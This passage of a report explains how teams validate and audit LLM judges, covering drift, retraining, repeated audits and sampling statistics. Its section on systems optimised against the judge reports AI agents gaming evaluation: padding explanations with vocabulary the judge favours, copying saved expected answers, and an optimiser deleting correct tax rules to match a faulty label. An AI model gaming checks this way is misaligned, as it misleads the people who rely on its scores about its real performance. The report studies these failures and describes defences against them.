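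The method also creates unnecessary work. About four in ten of the sentences it picked out were not marked by a majority of annotators, and some participants found the number of passages overwhelming. Evalet gives every passage equal weight, so a minor flaw counts as much as a dangerous instruction. Its scores still matched people's preferences on 80% of 432 pairs of chatbot answers, compared with 76% for ratings from 1 to 5. Part of that advantage may come from the researchers counting ties as errors, since ties are more likely on a five-point scale.

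### Criteria, labels or small claims

The three designs make different errors easy to find.

| | EvalAssist | EvalGen | Evalet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main human task** | Write and revise a criterion | Grade a sample of outputs | Check judgements on short passages |
| **Errors it helps reveal** | Misread instructions and verdicts that change with the order | Checks that contradict human grades | Inconsistent treatment of similar passages |
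| **Errors it can miss** | Mistakes that the user comes to accept | Failures that don't appear in the sample | Omissions and passages that the judge overlooked |
| **Time in the user study** | Logged but not reported | Up to 40 minutes, with no comparison | 15 minutes to find problems with each interface |

Evalet has the best evidence on saving time. Its users found a problem with the judge about every 4.4 minutes, compared with 6.5 minutes for people who saw overall scores. At an illustrative rate of $50 an hour, that is about $3.70 per problem instead of $5.40. These figures exclude the time spent writing criteria and the fees for running the judge, which the study does not report. EvalGen's users graded outputs while they waited for the software, so grading caused little extra delay, but the study didn't measure whether they finished sooner than they would have without it.

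None of the three studies checked whether people in later work accepted more of the judge's right verdicts and fewer of its wrong ones. Evalet's participants said they could judge more carefully when to trust the evaluations, but that is evidence about their attitude, and a change in attitude may not change behavior. On a related task, *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims in an LLM's answers about research papers to the supporting evidence. The interface lowered people's trust in the LLM without clearly changing how much they relied on its answers.

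What the software shows beside each claim also affects how well people find errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers using a full document, passages retrieved from it, or an LLM's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They worked faster with the retrieved passages than with the full document, with similar quality. They were also fast with the explanations, but relied on them too much and became less accurate. Evalet displays the judge's rating and reasoning beside each passage, so it could also lead people to rely too much on the judge and miss errors.

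A team can combine the three kinds of work. The customer-service company could first have reviewers read about 50 varied answers and write criteria as they go. It could then run the judge on those answers and use passage-level judgements to find where the judge misapplies the criteria. Once the criteria stop changing, reviewers could label a fresh random sample of 400 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The first 50 should not count towards the 400, because the reviewers' standards were still changing when they read them.

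## When should trust in a judge be revised?

A team that has validated a judge should check it again when it starts grading new kinds of output, when the judge itself changes, or when someone has tuned a system to raise the judge's score.

A judge may get worse without its scores showing a problem. Suppose the customer-service company's new chatbot gives the same share of good answers as the old one (80%), but its bad answers are more persuasive, so the judge's specificity falls from 60% to 40% (an illustrative figure). The judge's pass rate then rises from 84% to 88%, which makes the chatbot look better to the company.

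### Newer answers and new questions

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied how judges trained on older models' answers cope with newer ones. They fine-tuned three open models as judges by training them further on examples of good grading, using three methods for each. In the main tests, the judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer to a maths problem and had to pick the correct one. The older answering models solved 17% to 26% of the problems and the newer ones 42% to 50%. The researchers sorted these models into older and newer by accuracy, which only roughly matches their release dates, so "newer" here mostly means "stronger".

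| Comparison | Change in the judge's accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A judge trained on older answers grades newer answers instead of older ones | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| A judge trained on newer answers replaces it for grading newer answers | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| A judge trained on newer answers replaces it for grading older answers | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| A judge grades answers to new questions instead of questions from its training | −10.2 to +0.6 |

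The drop in the first row is more likely due to out-of-date training than to newer answers being harder to grade, since eight of the nine judges trained on newer answers were more accurate on newer answers than on older ones. A team that still grades older systems can replace an old judge fairly safely, because the new judges lost little accuracy on older answers and sometimes gained.

A team may not need to train a new judge from scratch. When the researchers took three judges trained on older answers and trained them further on newer ones, two came within a point of judges trained only on newer answers. The third remained 3.3 points behind.

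New questions often reduced a judge's reliability more than new answers did. A company that launches a subscription service should therefore check its judge on questions about subscriptions, even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

These judges were fairly small, specially trained models. A general-purpose model that works from written instructions has no such training to go out of date, but its validation still can. For example, OpenAI's grader agreed with experts less often on the work of more capable OpenAI models.

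### Taobao's reviews at version updates

The Chinese shopping app Taobao uses a system called RecGPT to infer shoppers' interests, predict which products they want and explain its recommendations. An LLM judge checks the quality of these outputs. According to *RecGPT Technical Report* (RecGPT Team, 2025), a fixed judge becomes less reliable as shoppers' habits change, new kinds of product appear and the business revises its standards.

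At each major version update, experts label recent outputs, and the team compares their labels with the judge's verdicts. If the judge has become substantially worse, the team trains it further on the new labels. The team prioritizes recent labels for common verdicts but also keeps labels from earlier rounds for rare ones, because a judge trained on few examples of a verdict tends not to give it.

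Training on human labels raised the judge's accuracy from 57% to 90% on explanations, from 68% to 77% on shoppers' interests and from 87% to 93% on product predictions. These figures compare the trained judge with the general-purpose model it started from, so they don't show how quickly a trained judge becomes less accurate over time. The team also doesn't specify how many outputs the experts label at each update or how large a drop leads to retraining.

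Retraining can change the kind of errors a judge makes as well as their number. On shoppers' interests, the judge passed 86% of good outputs after retraining, down from 98%. The published figures imply that it caught about 60% of bad outputs, up from about 12%. Any correction based on the old error rates would be badly wrong for the new judge, so the team has to measure the rates again, using expert labels that it kept out of the training.

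### New versions of the judge

A judge can also change while the outputs stay the same. *Smoothing out LLM variance*, from the AI data company Scale, reports that an identical test run on different days gave results that differed by as much as 10–15%. A team that saw such a difference after changing its chatbot could easily, and wrongly, attribute it to that change.

A simple safeguard is to keep a set of old outputs with their human labels and run the judge on them again whenever its model or prompt changes. The company already has 400 labelled answers, so each check costs about $4 at one cent per answer and takes no human time.

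A re-check of the judge should compare both kinds of error, not just agreement with the reviewers. The current judge wrongly fails 16 good answers and wrongly passes 32 bad ones. Suppose a new version wrongly fails 32 and wrongly passes 16 (illustrative figures). Agreement is still 88%, but the pass rate falls from 84% to 76%. Anyone who compared this month's score with last month's would think the chatbot had got worse.

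The company should also run the check on a schedule, since a provider can update a model without changing its name. But saved answers can't reveal problems with new kinds of output, and a change in refund policy can make some old labels wrong.

### Systems optimised against the judge

When developers keep whichever changes raise the score a judge gives, a system's scores may rise even though it gets no better at its task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of automated improvement, mostly of AI agents that review contracts. One language model rewrote an agent's instructions, and an automatic evaluation determined whether to keep the new version.

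In one case, the new instructions made the agent fill its explanations with vocabulary the judge favoured. The share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding problems in contracts.

Other failures came from the software and data around the judge. Some agents found saved results containing the expected answers and copied them. One agent scored 100% on a test this way, compared with 68.1% without access to those files. In another case, a data error marked an agreement as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission, so the improvement process deleted the agent's tax rules to make it agree with the label.

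In one failure, the process replaced a code-quality judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge's replies became unreadable. The software then recorded a default score of 3 out of 5 for everything. These default scores happened to be closer to the human scores than the original judge's ratings were, so the process selected the broken prompt as the best.

Wahi's remedy is to treat the judge as an adviser and give the final say to fixed checks:

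1. Agents run in a sealed environment without tools or saved results.
2. Separate models diagnose failures, propose changes and review them, and none of these models can apply a change.
3. Software limits the number of edits and examples, rejects instructions to read files or run commands, and confirms that the output format still works.
4. The models that propose and review changes never see a set of test cases kept aside for checking.
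5. Some tests include a "canary", a case that no honest agent could pass, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

A rejection by the software overrides the reviewing model's approval. After each change, the software also reruns the tests and reverses the change if the pass rate has fallen.

Over about 50 rounds, the checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. The reviewing model had approved six of these, which then lowered the test results, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The total of 13 somewhat overstates what the checks achieved. It includes the placeholder incident, which Wahi elsewhere says only a human audit caught, and two rejections that happened because the rewriting model's instructions allowed more examples than the software did.

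The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how common they are or how much the checks help. All the models came from one family, most test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate came from a single run. Of the 54 labels for code quality, 39 came from a model tuned to match human experts. In the best test of whether improvements carried over to new cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases used for improvement and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on the 19 held out.

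Held-out cases also have a limit when the same judge grades them. Wording that fools the judge on one set will probably fool it on the other, so both scores will rise. To detect this, people should grade random outputs from the old and new versions without knowing which is which. With 100 outputs from each version, the difference in human pass rates would have a margin of error of about 11 points, small enough to expose a false gain like the one from 23.1% to 80.0%. Checking a claimed gain of five points would take about 500 outputs from each version just to narrow the margin to five points.

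Developers can cause the same problem by hand. If the company tries 20 equally good prompts and the judge grades 400 answers from each, the highest-scoring prompt will land about three points above average by chance. Grading a fresh set of answers would remove that lead, but not any advantage the prompt gained from the judge's biases.

Tuning the judge carries a similar risk. Wahi adjusted one until it matched the reference score for 80% of 15 code directories, but it matched for only 51.9% of all 54. The company's 400 saved answers are therefore useful for checking a new version of the judge only if nobody has used them to write its prompt.

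### Google's audit guidance

Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges in October 2026. As Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes it, the method has three parts:

1. Have the judge score the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
2. Compare the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, such as kappa.
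3. Use several judges. Each can grade a single criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for factual accuracy. At least two different models should also grade the same outputs, since a growing gap between them can show that evaluation quality is slipping before any person looks.

The first part takes little effort to repeat after every change, and software can extend it to test for other weaknesses. RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness*, for example, generates and runs stress tests for a judge. But a judge can pass a stability test and still be biased. Norman and colleagues found consistent judges that had position bias.

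The third part can fail because different models often make the same mistakes. Kohli, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had each labelled. Together, the nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If every pair of judges' errors has a correlation of ρ, then averaging n judges is worth

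n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, that is 2.0, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.3. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

A new disagreement between two judges is therefore a good reason to investigate, but continued agreement is weak evidence that both still work. If the company changes its refund deadline and nobody updates the judges' instructions, both may keep grading by the old deadline and still agree. Only the second part of Google's method, comparison with people, would reveal the error.

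### An audit plan

The company can keep making that comparison by having people review a random sample of the verdicts it accepts. If they reviewed only uncertain cases, they would learn little about the judge's confident errors.

Finding no errors doesn't prove that there are none. If a share p of accepted verdicts is wrong, the chance of drawing n verdicts without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

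(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean reviews, the upper limit is 3/300, or 1% (the exact figure is 0.99%). At an illustrative price of $2 each, these reviews would cost $600.

| Errors found | Upper limit after 300 reviews | Reviews needed for an upper limit below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

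The company should fix the number of reviews in advance. If it extends the sample each time it finds an error, it gives itself several chances to get below 1%, and the true confidence is less than 95%.

The rule also holds only if reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a fraction r of errors, the upper limit becomes about 3/(rn), so reviewers who miss half the errors would need 600 reviews with no errors found to support the same claim.

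Nor does a limit for the whole log apply to each topic within it. If only 10 of the 300 answers concern refunds, all 10 could be right while the judge is wrong on up to 26% of refund answers. (The shortcut gives 30%, because it is less accurate for small samples.)

The company could spread the work over time by reviewing 50 accepted verdicts a week for $100 and investigating whenever it finds three or more errors. If the true error rate stays at 1%, this rule will cause a false alarm about once every 70 weeks. If the rate jumps to 10%, the company has an 89% chance of noticing in the first week. A rise to 5% is harder to spot. The company has a 46% chance of noticing it in the first week and a 91% chance within four weeks.

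The 300 reviews from six clean weeks can be counted together only if nothing important changed during that time. After a change of judge, chatbot or policy, the count should start again.

### When to review more, and when less

Some changes call for a new check even if every recent audit was clean.

| Change or warning sign | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| New judge model or prompt | Run it on the saved answers and recalculate both error rates |
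| New chatbot, product or customer group | Label a fresh random sample before relying on the judge |
| New policy or grading criterion | Update the judge's instructions and the affected labels, then test it again |
| Large gain after optimisation against the judge | Have people compare the old and new versions blind |
| Three or more errors in a weekly audit | Look for a shared cause and send similar answers to people until the judge passes a new test |

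An unexplained change in the judge's pass rate, or in the share of cases it marks as uncertain, is also worth investigating, as is a rise in complaints about answers it passed. None of these signals proves that the judge has become worse, since the chatbot or its customers may have changed instead, but checking a small random sample of its verdicts can usually show whether the problem is serious.

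Less review is reasonable when random audits since the last change put the error rate well below the break-even point for escalation. An upper limit of 1% on the error rate is far below the 10% break-even point for errors that cost $20, but too high for errors that cost $500, where the break-even point is 0.4%.

Even then, the company should reduce its audits instead of ending them. Reviewing 20 verdicts a week would cost $40 instead of $100. If two errors triggered an investigation, false alarms would be about as rare as before, but the chance of noticing a jump in the error rate to 10% in the first week would fall from 89% to 61%. The company can accept that delay more easily when the errors are clumsy wording than when they are refunds it would have to honour.
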